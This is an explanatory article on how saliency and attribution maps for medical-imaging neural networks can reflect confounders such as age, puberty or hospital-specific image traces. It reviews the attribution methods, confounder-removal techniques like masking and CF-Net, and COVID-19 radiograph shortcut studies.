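# When saliency explanations of image models reflect confounding with other variables

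## What attribution maps show and how a third variable enters

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. Software usually displays the scores as colours laid over the original image, such as a chest X-ray or brain scan. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model, and clinicians may use them to decide whether to trust a prediction. Brain-imaging researchers also use them as evidence about disease. If a model can separate patients from healthy people and the map highlights a certain structure, they may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the disease affects that structure.

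The conclusion can be wrong when a third variable is involved. For example, the patients in a study may be older than the healthy people, and age also changes the brain. A model could then tell the two groups apart by recognising age, and the map would highlight the places where age is visible. Whether this happens depends on how the model turns pixels into a score and how the mapping method traces that score back to the pixels.

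### From pixels to a score

Most models in this literature are convolutional networks, which pass a picture through a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters (grids of numbers) over the previous layer's output and sets negative responses to zero, a step called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Many layers then keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where the filter's pattern occurs in the picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced feature maps back to pixels in a network trained on 1.3 million photographs. The second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects. One feature map in the fifth layer responded to the grass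 in the background rather than the objects in front of it.

Background grass can become a feature because training adjusts the numbers in the filters to bring the predicted probabilities close to the labels on the training pictures, and any pattern that helps can be used. *Confounder-Aware Visualization of ConvNets* (Zhao, Adeli and colleagues, 2019) divides a network for brain scans into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of features, and a predictor, which turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. A feature might measure how wide a cavity is. The predictor receives only this number, which is the same whether disease or age widened the cavity.

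### From the score back to pixels

The oldest of the methods in common use is the gradient map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain it from the simplest possible model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score. For the score $S_c$ of class $c$ and pixel $x_i$, the map is

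$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A large value means that a tiny change in the pixel would change the score a good deal.

Gradients have a known blind spot, for which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually an entirely black one, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

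$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions for all pixels sum to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always receives zero attribution because it doesn't differ from the baseline. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates this on photographs and proposes expected gradients, a variant that draws its baselines from a whole dataset. The problem matters for brain scans because the fluid-filled ventricles are dark on the commonly used T1-weighted scans.

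Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

The result looks clearer, and using more than about 50 copies hardly changes it. Smilkov and colleagues caution that the speckle might have accurately described the network, in which case smoothing would remove real information.

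Guided backpropagation produces clean-looking maps by altering the gradient calculation. At each ReLU, it sets the backward signal to zero wherever the unit was inactive or the signal is negative, so that only supporting evidence gets through. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), who introduced the method in *Striving for Simplicity*, note that the result is no longer a true gradient.

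Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the score as a quantity to share out. Each unit $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. The total stays constant from layer to layer down to the pixels, where positive values count as evidence for the class and negative values as evidence against it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that a constant total does not by itself make a map meaningful. They construct a rule that conserves the total but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction.

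Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to obtain a weight $\alpha_k^c$, and then combine the feature maps and discard negative values:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In the networks tested, Grad-CAM produced a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which software then enlarges to fit the image. The highlighted regions therefore have soft edges regardless of what the model responded to.

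Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not its ball, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". The test is easy to understand, but a picture with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, warn that this difference may account for part of the change in output.

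All seven methods need only the trained model, one image and a few settings, except that expected gradients also uses other images, without their labels. None of them uses the true label, the patient's age or the make-up of the study group. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard this as a basic limitation, because the same model weights can mean quite different things depending on how the variables in the training data are related.

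### A disease group older than its controls

A study might compare brain scans of patients with scans of healthy controls. The ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities inside the brain, widen with age. Munroe and colleagues describe a causal model that Pawlowski and colleagues built on scans from the UK Biobank. In this model, age affects brain volume, age and brain volume affect ventricular volume, and the two volumes affect the image. When Pawlowski's group changed the age for a 49-year-old's scan to 80, the model generated a brain with larger ventricles and less tissue.

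Suppose that the disease does nothing to the brain, that ventricles gain 5 millilitres per decade, and that the patients are on average ten years older than the controls. The patients' ventricles will be about 5 millilitres larger on average, so a model that measures ventricles will distinguish patients from controls better than chance. Age is a confounder, a variable that influences both the image and the label and so links them even when the disease has no effect on the brain. It influences the label because older people have the disease more often. If the disease were equally common at all ages, recruiting older patients than controls could still create the same link. Zhao and colleagues use a looser definition that covers this case, in which a confounder is any variable that correlates with both the image and the label.

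In another version of the study, patients and controls have the same ages, and the disease does widen the ventricles. Age still makes ventricle size vary, which blurs the difference between the groups. If the grooves on the brain's surface widen with age but not with this disease, a model can estimate age from the grooves and subtract the expected widening from the ventricle size. The grooves are then a suppressor, an input feature that has no statistical relation to the label but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give a comparable example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, yet a good model may need age to correct for its effect on baseline blood pressure. They also show algebraically that the best linear model can place a large weight on a suppressor.

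A mediator is a variable through which the cause of interest acts. Some diseases may speed up brain ageing, as researchers have suggested of HIV, and wide ventricles are then one of the disease's effects. In that case, a patient's brain looks older than the patient's calendar age. Comparing patients with controls of the same calendar age preserves this effect, while correcting for how old the brain looks would remove it. It is hard to tell ordinary from accelerated ageing on a scan, because both can change the brain in much the same way.

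The separate term "shortcut" refers to a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In the study with older patients, ventricular width is a shortcut if the model is then used at a clinic where patients and controls are the same age, because width no longer helps predict the label there. If patients are older than controls everywhere the model is used, width may continue to predict well but still be useless as evidence about what the disease does to the brain.

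### Four meanings of "important"

A reader who sees highlighted ventricles may take the highlighting to mean that the model's output depends on that region, that the region is statistically associated with the label, that the disease caused what is visible there, or that a clinician would examine the region. The table applies these four interpretations to the two versions of the study. The map is correct about the model in both.

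| Meaning of "this region is important" | Ventricles; patients older, disease harmless to the brain | Surface grooves; ages equal, disease widens the ventricles |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on it | Yes | Yes |
| It is associated with the label | Yes | No |
| The disease caused its appearance | No | No |
| A clinician would look there | Quite possibly | No |

The grooves are the extreme case, because the map correctly shows what the model depends on but is wrong under every other meaning. The ventricles are probably more dangerous in practice, because the map matches what a clinician expects to see. Haufe and colleagues describe a radiologist who trusts a model's cancer diagnosis because its map marks the same tissue the radiologist considers cancerous. This agreement is reassuring, but it cannot show that the disease caused the signal.

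Attribution methods describe how the score responds to changes in pixel values, including combinations of pixels that no living brain would produce. They do not describe how the score would change if the person changed. If someone edits the scan so that only the grooves widen, the score falls because the model estimates a greater age and makes a larger correction to the ventricles. But if the person grows ten years older, the grooves and ventricles widen together, and the score may barely move.

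Some of the confusion began with the papers that introduced the methods. Simonyan and colleagues expected the most influential pixels to lie on the object, and entered their maps in a contest for locating objects. Smilkov and colleagues looked for "visual coherence", meaning highlights on the object and not on the background. This check is sensible if the model is sound, but if the model relies on the background, the check would give a low rating to a map that correctly showed this.

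### An unfaithful map or a confounded model

When a map looks wrong or leads to a wrong conclusion, the fault may lie in the map or in the model. A map is faithful if it correctly shows what the model's output depends on. In the study with equal ages, a sound model might measure the ventricles, which the disease has widened. Integrated gradients with a black baseline could leave the dark interior of the ventricles blank and colour the brighter tissue around them, and a reader might wrongly decide that the model ignores the ventricles. In the study with older patients, a faithful map marks the ventricles, and a reader who concludes that the disease widens them is right about the model but wrong about the disease. A different attribution method might fix the first problem but not the second, which comes from the data. Both problems can also occur at once, and an unfaithful map may then hide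 the confounded region altogether.

Telling these situations apart is difficult. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors of the model, errors of the attribution method and artefacts of altering the image. One such test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and checks that the output drops, but the output may drop because the damaged picture looks unnatural. Comparing methods does not settle the matter either. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their reference for faithfulness and measured how closely other maps matched its ranking of image regions across 2,510 images, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168. They took this as evidence in favour of Grad-CAM, which is fair as a comparison between the two, but agreement was weak for both and occlusion has its own faults.

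The same paper describes a case in which saliency maps did help expose a bad model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. It did well on further pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. The Grad-CAM maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test rose to 90%. The maps showed where to look, but a face also shows age, expression and glasses, so the researchers also needed the pattern of errors and a count of the men and women in the training pictures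 to identify gender as the cue.

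## Age in brain scans: how maps change when the confounder is removed

Adding pictures of male nurses and female doctors improved the classifier of doctors and nurses. Brain-imaging researchers can rarely rebalance their data this easily, and if they discard every participant who has no counterpart of the same age, they may have too few scans left to train a network. A group at Stanford University and the research institute SRI International therefore kept the whole unbalanced sample and tried to remove the effect of age, first from the map and then from the model.

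Both attempts used T1-weighted scans of 223 healthy controls and 122 people with HIV. The controls had a mean age of 45 years (SD 17) and the patients 51 (SD 8.3). The control group therefore contained many more young adults, and a network could do fairly well by labelling young-looking brains as healthy.

### Masking the features that vary with age

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues began with an ordinary convolutional network. They reduced each scan to 64 by 64 by 64 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), gave the network one hemisphere at a time, and made slightly shifted and rotated copies until each group had 1,024 training images. The encoder turned each scan into 4,096 features. The network's accuracy on people outside the training set was 73%, corrected for unequal group sizes. The researchers then retrained it on all 345 people to produce the maps.

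Their method has two steps. The first tests each feature for a link with age. For feature $j$, a linear regression describes its values $f^j$ across the training images in terms of the network's scores $s$ and the people's ages $z$:

$$f^j = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 z$$

If $\beta_2$ differs significantly from zero (p < 0.05), the feature varies with age in a way that the score doesn't account for, and the method counts it as confounded. The results form a mask, in which $b^j$ is 0 for confounded features and 1 for the rest. Zhao and colleagues test features rather than voxels because a feature records a pattern that can be compared across people, unlike the brightness of a single voxel.

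The second step uses the mask to change the gradient map. A voxel affects the score only by way of the features, so its gradient is a sum with one term per feature: how much the feature affects the score, multiplied by how much the voxel affects the feature. The masked map leaves out the terms for confounded features:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4096} b^j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial f^j}\,\frac{\partial f^j}{\partial I_v}$$

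Here $I_v$ is the brightness of voxel $v$. Zhao and colleagues call this partial back-propagation. They insert a layer between the encoder and the predictor that fixes each confounded feature at its value for the given scan. Changing a voxel can then affect the score only through the remaining features. The network's weights do not change.

In the HIV data, the test flagged 804 of the 4,096 features. When the method left these out, the posterior part of the ventricles became less salient. Zhao and colleagues concluded that this region had reflected ageing, not HIV, and noted that ventricles are known to grow with age.

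If none of the features varied with age, about 205 would still pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance, so most of the 804 flagged features probably are associated with age. That estimate assumes the test treated each person as one observation, but the paper defines the test over the 2,048 training images, which were generated from 345 people. If the regression treated images of the same person as separate people, its p-values were too small and it flagged too many features.

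The same researchers applied the method to scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21, from which a network predicted sex with 89.5% accuracy. The two groups did not differ in age, but the girls were further through puberty, averaging 3.41 on a scale of pubertal development compared with 2.86 for the boys. After masking, the sex difference appeared mainly in the temporal lobe, while the puberty effects lay mostly in frontal and lower parietal areas. Saliency also weakened in the caudate, a deep brain structure that earlier studies had often found to be proportionately larger in females across different ages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that puberty contributes to the difference there. Alternatively, the mask may have removed part of a genuine sex difference, because sex influences when puberty begins and pubertal stage is therefore partly a mediator.

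### What the feature test can detect

To check the method against a known answer, Zhao and colleagues generated 512 small images for each of two groups. Every image contained four blurred blobs. The width of each blob was chosen at random, between 2 and 6 in the first group and between 4 and 8 in the second, so all four blobs were equally useful for telling the groups apart. The average gradient map showed all four. The researchers then treated the widths of two diagonally opposite blobs as confounders and applied the test and the mask. The new map showed only the other two blobs.

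The same rule generated all four blobs, so nothing in the images made those two confounders. The experiment shows that the method can remove a variable that a researcher has named, but not that it can separate confounding from disease. If the two widths had been real effects of a disease, the method would have removed them just as well.

The test flagged every feature that belonged to the declared blobs, but also several that belonged to the others. Zhao and colleagues accept these false positives as a consequence of a cautious test, and a stricter threshold could reduce them. But they may have a more systematic cause. Suppose the score $s$ is the sum of a disease feature $d$, which is unrelated to age, and a feature $a$, which equals age. Then $d = s - a$, so a regression of $d$ on the score and age gives age a coefficient of −1, and the test flags the disease feature as confounded.

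The regression can also err the other way, by passing a feature that reflects age. If the score depends on a single feature, such as the width of the ventricles, the score explains that feature completely and leaves nothing for age to explain. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is then zero and the feature passes, even if the network only estimates age. A real network mixes thousands of features, so neither extreme will apply exactly, but both show that $\beta_2$ does not reliably show what a feature measures. The regression is also linear, so it could miss a feature that is high in the young and the old and low in between.

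Even with a perfect test, the masked map would not be faithful to the original network, which still uses all 804 flagged features to make predictions. A doctor who received the masked map with a diagnosis would see only some of the reasons for it and would miss those that most deserved attention. This matters less to a neuroscientist who wants to know where HIV affects the brain. But the network learned the remaining features while age was available as a cue, and it might have learned others without it. At the end of the paper, Zhao and colleagues propose controlling for confounders during training.

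### CF-Net: removing age during training

They did this a year later. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, introduced the confounder-free neural network, or CF-Net, and tested it on the same 345 people. CF-Net has the usual feature extractor and a predictor of the diagnosis, plus a small third network that estimates age from the extracted features. With one confounder, the training objective amounts to

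$$\min_{\theta_{fe},\,\theta_p}\;\max_{\theta_{cp}}\; L_p + \lambda\,\mathrm{corr}^2(c,\hat{c})$$

where $L_p$ is the error in predicting the diagnosis, $c$ is a person's real age, $\hat{c}$ is the age that the third network estimates, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The three $\theta$ symbols stand for the weights of the feature extractor, the diagnosis predictor and the age predictor. Each round of training first adjusts the extractor and the diagnosis predictor to reduce the diagnostic error. It then adjusts the age predictor to raise the correlation between estimated and real age, and finally adjusts the extractor to lower that correlation. Because two parts of the system pull the same quantity in opposite directions, the technique is called adversarial training.

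The two steps that concern age use only the controls. Diagnosis and age are correlated in the full sample of 345 people, so any feature that predicts the diagnosis will also predict age to some extent. Requiring features to be unrelated to age across the full sample would therefore make the diagnosis harder to predict. CF-Net requires only that features be independent of age among people with the same diagnosis. The CF-Net paper uses the controls for this, on the view that HIV speeds up brain ageing and so only the controls show normal ageing.

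For the evaluation, the researchers also formed a matched subset of 122 patients and 122 controls with the same age distribution. The table compares CF-Net with an ordinary network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies among patients and among controls, and recall is the share of patients the network identifies. The cutoff between younger and older people is 50.4 years.

| Measure | Ordinary network | CF-Net |
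|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all subjects | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, matched subset | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Recall, younger patients in the matched subset | 36.3% | 62.7% |
| Recall, older patients in the matched subset | 65.7% | 76.4% |
| Correlation of real age with age estimated from the features (controls) | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The ordinary network's performance fell by about three percentage points when age could no longer help it, while CF-Net's did not fall. The ordinary network also missed nearly two-thirds of the younger patients, as one would expect if it treated young-looking brains as healthy. The difference between the two networks might be due to chance in the full sample (p = 0.068), but the evidence for a difference is stronger in the matched subset (p = 0.035). CF-Net had better recall but also mistook more controls for patients. In the matched subset, 73.0% of its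 positive diagnoses were correct, compared with 84.4% for the ordinary network.

The researchers obtained the correlations in the last row by training a new age predictor on the finished features and applying it to controls not used to train it. This is a better check than using the age predictor from the original training, which might have failed only because the extractor had adapted to it. A second measure, which also responds to non-linear relationships, fell from 0.21 to 0.07. These figures and the recall in younger patients, none of which depend on a map, are good evidence that the ordinary network relied on age and that CF-Net relied on it much less.

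The gradient maps changed as well. The ordinary network's map highlighted areas near the ventricles and the cerebellum, which both change markedly with age. CF-Net's map gave more weight to the precentral and postcentral gyri, two strips of the brain's surface that deal with movement and touch and that earlier research has often linked to HIV. The temporal lobe, the inferior frontal gyrus, the hippocampus and the amygdala were also prominent. Unlike the masked map of 2019, this map describes a network as it actually runs, but that network is different from the ordinary one. The shift shows that a model can diagnose HIV about equally well or better from other regions, but it doesn't show that the ventricles hold no information about HIV.

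The researchers repeated the experiment on the 674 adolescents, with either boys or girls as the group for the puberty steps. Using boys gave a balanced accuracy of 88.5% on a subset matched for puberty, compared with 84.3% using girls and 87.3% for the ordinary network. The researchers explain that the boys covered the full range of puberty scores, while few of the girls were at an early stage. Using everyone, which ignored the link between sex and puberty, lowered accuracy to 83.3%.

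The map from the version that used boys highlighted only structures beneath the cortex. The 2019 masked map, for the same adolescents and the same confounder, had placed the sex difference mainly in the temporal lobe and had made the caudate, which lies beneath the cortex, less prominent. The maps came from different networks, so each could be accurate for its own. But as evidence of where boys' and girls' brains differ, they conflict, and we cannot decide between them from the scans.

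### Checking a corrected map without a known answer

No one knows which voxels of a real scan reflect HIV and which reflect age, so both papers compare their maps with earlier findings about the brain. Munroe and colleagues call agreement with such findings biological validity, one of five properties that the 75 neuroimaging studies in their review assessed. The comparison is a weaker test when those findings would support either result.

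In *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network that divides the features of a scan into three sets: one for the disease, one for age, sex and hospital, and one for other differences between individuals. They applied it to mild cognitive impairment, a condition that often precedes Alzheimer's disease. The disease map still highlighted the left lateral ventricle, along with the right amygdala and parts of the frontal lobe, including the precentral gyrus. They regard this as a sign that the method works, because ventricles enlarge in early Alzheimer's disease. In the HIV study, the ventricle fading from the map was taken as a sign of success, because ventricles also enlarge with age. Both interpretations are reasonable, but if either result can count as evidence that a correction worked, the ventricle can't be used to test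 the correction.

Zhang and colleagues report a more direct check. Among people outside the training set, those closer in age had more similar age features, but not more similar disease features. This evidence is useful because their training objective rewards correct diagnosis, accurate age features and reconstruction of the input, but has no term that penalises age information in the disease features. They also replaced the most salient voxels in patients' scans with average values from healthy people, and the predicted probability of disease fell faster than when they replaced random voxels. This second result supports the map's faithfulness to the model, but has no bearing on whether the highlighted tissue reflects disease or age.

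The choice of attribution method can also affect how important the ventricles appear. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained a network to estimate age from brain scans and compared its maps for people with multiple sclerosis and for matched controls. With the same network and scans, the ventricles mattered more to the estimate in the patients according to layer-wise relevance propagation, but less according to SmoothGrad.

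To find out which methods were more reliable, Siegel and colleagues designed prediction tasks in which they knew where the relevant signal was. They used data from about 45,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Measurements of different brain regions rise and fall together, so a network trained to predict the volume of the hippocampus could infer it from the size of the ventricles. To prevent this, the researchers removed the shared variation from each measurement. As a check, they deleted the target region from the scans, after which the network could barely predict the corrected measurement. In these tasks, SmoothGrad consistently located the right region, while Grad-CAM often did not. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted many irrelevant areas, and the researchers suspect this is because it responds to sharp contrasts, such as the edges of the ventricles.

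The HIV maps came from plain gradients, which are closer to SmoothGrad than to the methods that failed, so there is no particular reason to think the ventricles in them were an artefact. But Siegel and colleagues stress that they deliberately excluded confounders from their experiments, which ordinary clinical data contain.

### The over-adjustment objection

Removing age from a model assumes that age is only a confounder. If HIV speeds up brain ageing, the signs of age partly mediate the disease's effect, and removing them removes some of that effect. Epidemiologists call this error over-adjustment. The simulation study *Not always towards the null* found that inappropriate adjustment for a mediator can weaken an estimated effect, exaggerate it or reverse its direction. A corrected map may therefore not be a conservative estimate of the disease's effect.

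How much this matters for the HIV maps depends on whether HIV enlarges the ventricles, and the evidence is mixed. *Focus on the Brain*, a review of HIV and alcoholism, describes enlarged ventricles in people with symptoms of HIV infection, with more enlargement at later clinical stages, but little or no abnormality in people without symptoms. If many of the 122 patients resembled those with symptoms, the ventricle faded in the maps partly because removing the effect of age also removed an effect of HIV. But *Effects of age, HIV, and HIV-associated clinical factors on neuropsychological functioning* examined people on effective treatment and found no significant association between infection and the volume of any brain region after correction for multiple tests. Older people had a larger right lateral ventricle and third ventricle, whether or not they had HIV. For patients like these, the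 2019 interpretation of the ventricles would be correct.

Researchers also disagree about whether HIV speeds up brain ageing. Nguchu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human immunodeficiency virus accelerates brain aging*, conclude that it does. *Implications and prospects of immunological and neuroimaging research in HIV-associated neurocognitive disorders* cites a two-year study by James Cole and colleagues in which middle-aged people on successful treatment showed no faster ageing than others. The answer may differ between brain regions. *Aging and Apolipoprotein E in HIV Infection* reports that the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, is smaller in people with HIV at every age, which some researchers attribute to accumulated damage from the infection. The loss in the corpus callosum, which connects the two hemispheres, grows with age and looks more like accelerated ageing. Correcting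 for age should work better for the putamen, because a constant deficit is easier to distinguish from the effect of getting older.

CF-Net's use of controls is meant to answer this objection, and it does help. Training doesn't penalise a feature for varying with age among patients, so the network can use a sign of disease that worsens with age in people with HIV but is unrelated to age in healthy people. Training also doesn't penalise a feature merely because the older group has more of it.

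Ventricle width also varies with age in healthy people. Training discourages CF-Net from using any feature that measures it directly, so enlargement caused by HIV is lost too. CF-Net receives a scan without the person's calendar age. From the ventricles alone, it can't distinguish a 45-year-old patient whose ventricles have widened by ten extra years' worth of ageing from a healthy 55-year-old. It could still detect the enlargement if HIV widened the ventricles out of proportion to other signs of age, because those signs could then act as suppressors, like the surface grooves in the earlier example. If the effects of HIV matched normal ageing everywhere in the brain, CF-Net would have no signal left to use. The ventricles are nearly absent from CF-Net's map, which we would expect if HIV had no effect on them, but also if its effect resembled ageing.

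Other corrections use each person's calendar age. *Age Correction in Dementia* describes one that removes age effects from the scans before comparing patients with controls. In Alzheimer's disease, the pattern of tissue loss after correction closely resembled the pattern from groups matched for age, and the correction made it easier to detect loss in younger patients. *Metadata Normalization* (2021) moves a similar calculation inside the network. An added layer uses linear regression to estimate how much of each feature is explained by recorded variables such as age, and passes on only the remainder. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (Vento, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed calculation with a penalty during training, so the approach also works in networks that can't process scans in large batches. In principle, a correction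 of this type can preserve accelerated ageing if it estimates normal ageing from healthy people and subtracts only what is normal for the patient's calendar age.

The simplest protection is still a sample in which patients and controls have the same ages. In the CF-Net paper, Zhao and colleagues call matched recruitment a fundamental strategy and add that if one group is entirely older than the other, no method is certain to remove the bias using the data alone. Their experiments dealt with one confounder at a time, identified in advance.

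### Age in the maps of recent studies

Many studies that publish attribution maps don't try to remove age from them. A common alternative is to group the maps by age and check whether they look alike. *Automated opportunistic screening for low bone mineral density* (Zhang, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) did this for a network that detects weak bones from CT scans of the head. Hospitals often scan the heads of older people after a fall, and such a network could pick out those who need a bone-density test. The study's 2,014 patients were almost 70 on average. Those with osteoporosis averaged 76 and those with normal bones 62, so age was strongly related to the label.

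The network received each patient's age and sex along with the images. To test whether the images contributed anything, the researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to age and sex alone. They compared the two models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with low bone density above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). The network reached 0.83 and the simple model 0.72. Among women the figures were 0.88 and 0.79, and among men 0.76 and 0.58. The images evidently held information beyond what the simple model could get from age and sex. For the narrower task of detecting osteoporosis in men, the network's advantage was not statistically significant (0.74 against 0.64), and the test set included only 78 men.

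Zhang and colleagues made occlusion maps with a 15-by-15-pixel square and averaged them within four groups, split by sex and by age (under 65, or 65 and over). The skull mattered most in all four groups, and the maps looked broadly similar. The researchers did not formally compare the maps and offer them only as a qualitative aid.

Similar maps for younger and older patients are weak evidence against confounding, because the skull changes with age and a network that estimated age from it would highlight the skull in both groups. The baseline model is a better safeguard. The network also already receives each patient's age, so estimating it would help it less. Neither fact establishes which property of the skull the network measures. Another possible confounder in the osteoporosis task, mentioned in the paper, is a thickening of the frontal bone that is common in women over 65. It might explain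 why that map was spread across the whole skull.

*Parcel2Progression* (2026) averages the saliency of each brain region within every combination of diagnosis and age band. It finds that regions in the inner temporal lobe, such as the hippocampus, remain prominent across ages in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment. This makes it less likely that a few very old patients produced the overall pattern. But sorting the maps by age after training doesn't change what the network learned, so if it learned signs of age, each band's map could still contain them.

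In brain-age studies, a network predicts people's ages from brain scans, and researchers study the difference between predicted and real age. In *Deep learning‐based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co‐pathology accelerates brain aging*, Ahmadi, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on 3,484 people without cognitive impairment. They applied it to 803 impaired people whose spinal fluid had been tested for signs of Alzheimer's disease and of Lewy bodies, which are abnormal protein deposits in nerve cells. Predicted age exceeded real age by an average of 6.6 years in people with signs of both, and by 4.3 years in people with signs of Alzheimer's disease alone.

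Brain-age networks tend to overestimate the age of younger people and underestimate that of older people, so Ahmadi and colleagues corrected the predicted ages with a linear formula based on age and sex. This only shifts and rescales the network's output, so it doesn't change the pattern of the maps. They also averaged the gradients within each group and subtracted the average map of unimpaired people, to try to cancel the regions that matter for anyone's age. SmoothGrad gave a similar pattern. Subtracting the map for Alzheimer's disease alone from the map for both conditions left differences in parts of the temporal lobe and near the cholinergic basal forebrain, a small area at the base of the brain.

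The two groups in that last comparison had similar average ages (73.5 and 74.3 years), so age is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Severity might explain some of it, since 52% of people with both conditions had dementia, compared with 41% of those with Alzheimer's disease alone. Subtracting one average map from another does not adjust for severity.

Ahmadi and colleagues treat the maps as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence of tissue loss. They used the maps and earlier research to choose regions, then compared the volumes of those regions using statistical models that adjusted for age, sex, cognitive status, education, genetic risk, recruitment site and head size. The occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, shows why the second stage was necessary. It was more salient in people with Lewy bodies, yet its volume at the first scan did not differ significantly between any of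 the impaired groups. Only the later scans showed a difference, with the occipital lobe shrinking 0.20 cubic centimetres a year faster in people with both Lewy bodies and Alzheimer's disease than in those with Alzheimer's disease alone. The maps and volumes come from the same participants, so the volumes are not a fully independent test, but unlike the maps, they measure tissue directly.

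## Hospitals, scanners and preprocessing: clinical confounders other than age

Matching patients and controls by age, or training a network such as CF-Net, protects a study only from confounding by the variable the researchers chose to correct. Medical images also carry traces of how a hospital produced them. Radiographers place lead letters beside the patient to mark left and right, each make of scanner processes its images differently, and research groups preprocess scans with software before training a network. These traces can become associated with a diagnosis when, for example, sick and healthy people go to different hospitals. Whether an attribution map can expose the problem depends largely on whether the trace occupies one corner of the image, as a lead letter does, or affects every pixel, as a scanner's processing does.

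### Markers and borders in COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported that their networks detected the disease almost perfectly from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn, and reported the results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021).

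Many earlier networks were trained on two collections of X-rays, one of people with COVID-19 and one of people without it, so anything that distinguished the collections also distinguished the diagnoses. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement with 112,120 X-rays of people without COVID-19 from one American hospital and 408 images of people with it from scientific papers and websites. They also built a second dataset, which they expected to be fairer because both parts came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 X-rays of people without COVID-19 from one hospital and 1,596 of people with it from several hospitals.

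Networks trained on either dataset reached an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from the sources used in training. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Since 0.5 is chance, the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better, and counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease did not help. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) points out that more data may not help either. Extra images from the same two sources would contain the same differences.

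The attribution maps, made with expected gradients, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one infected patient's X-ray the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm stood out. Radiologists do not routinely use these regions to look for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues attribute the highlighting to differences in how patients stood and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. In the Spanish dataset, the beam entered from the front in 58.1% of the images of infected patients but only 4.7% of the others.

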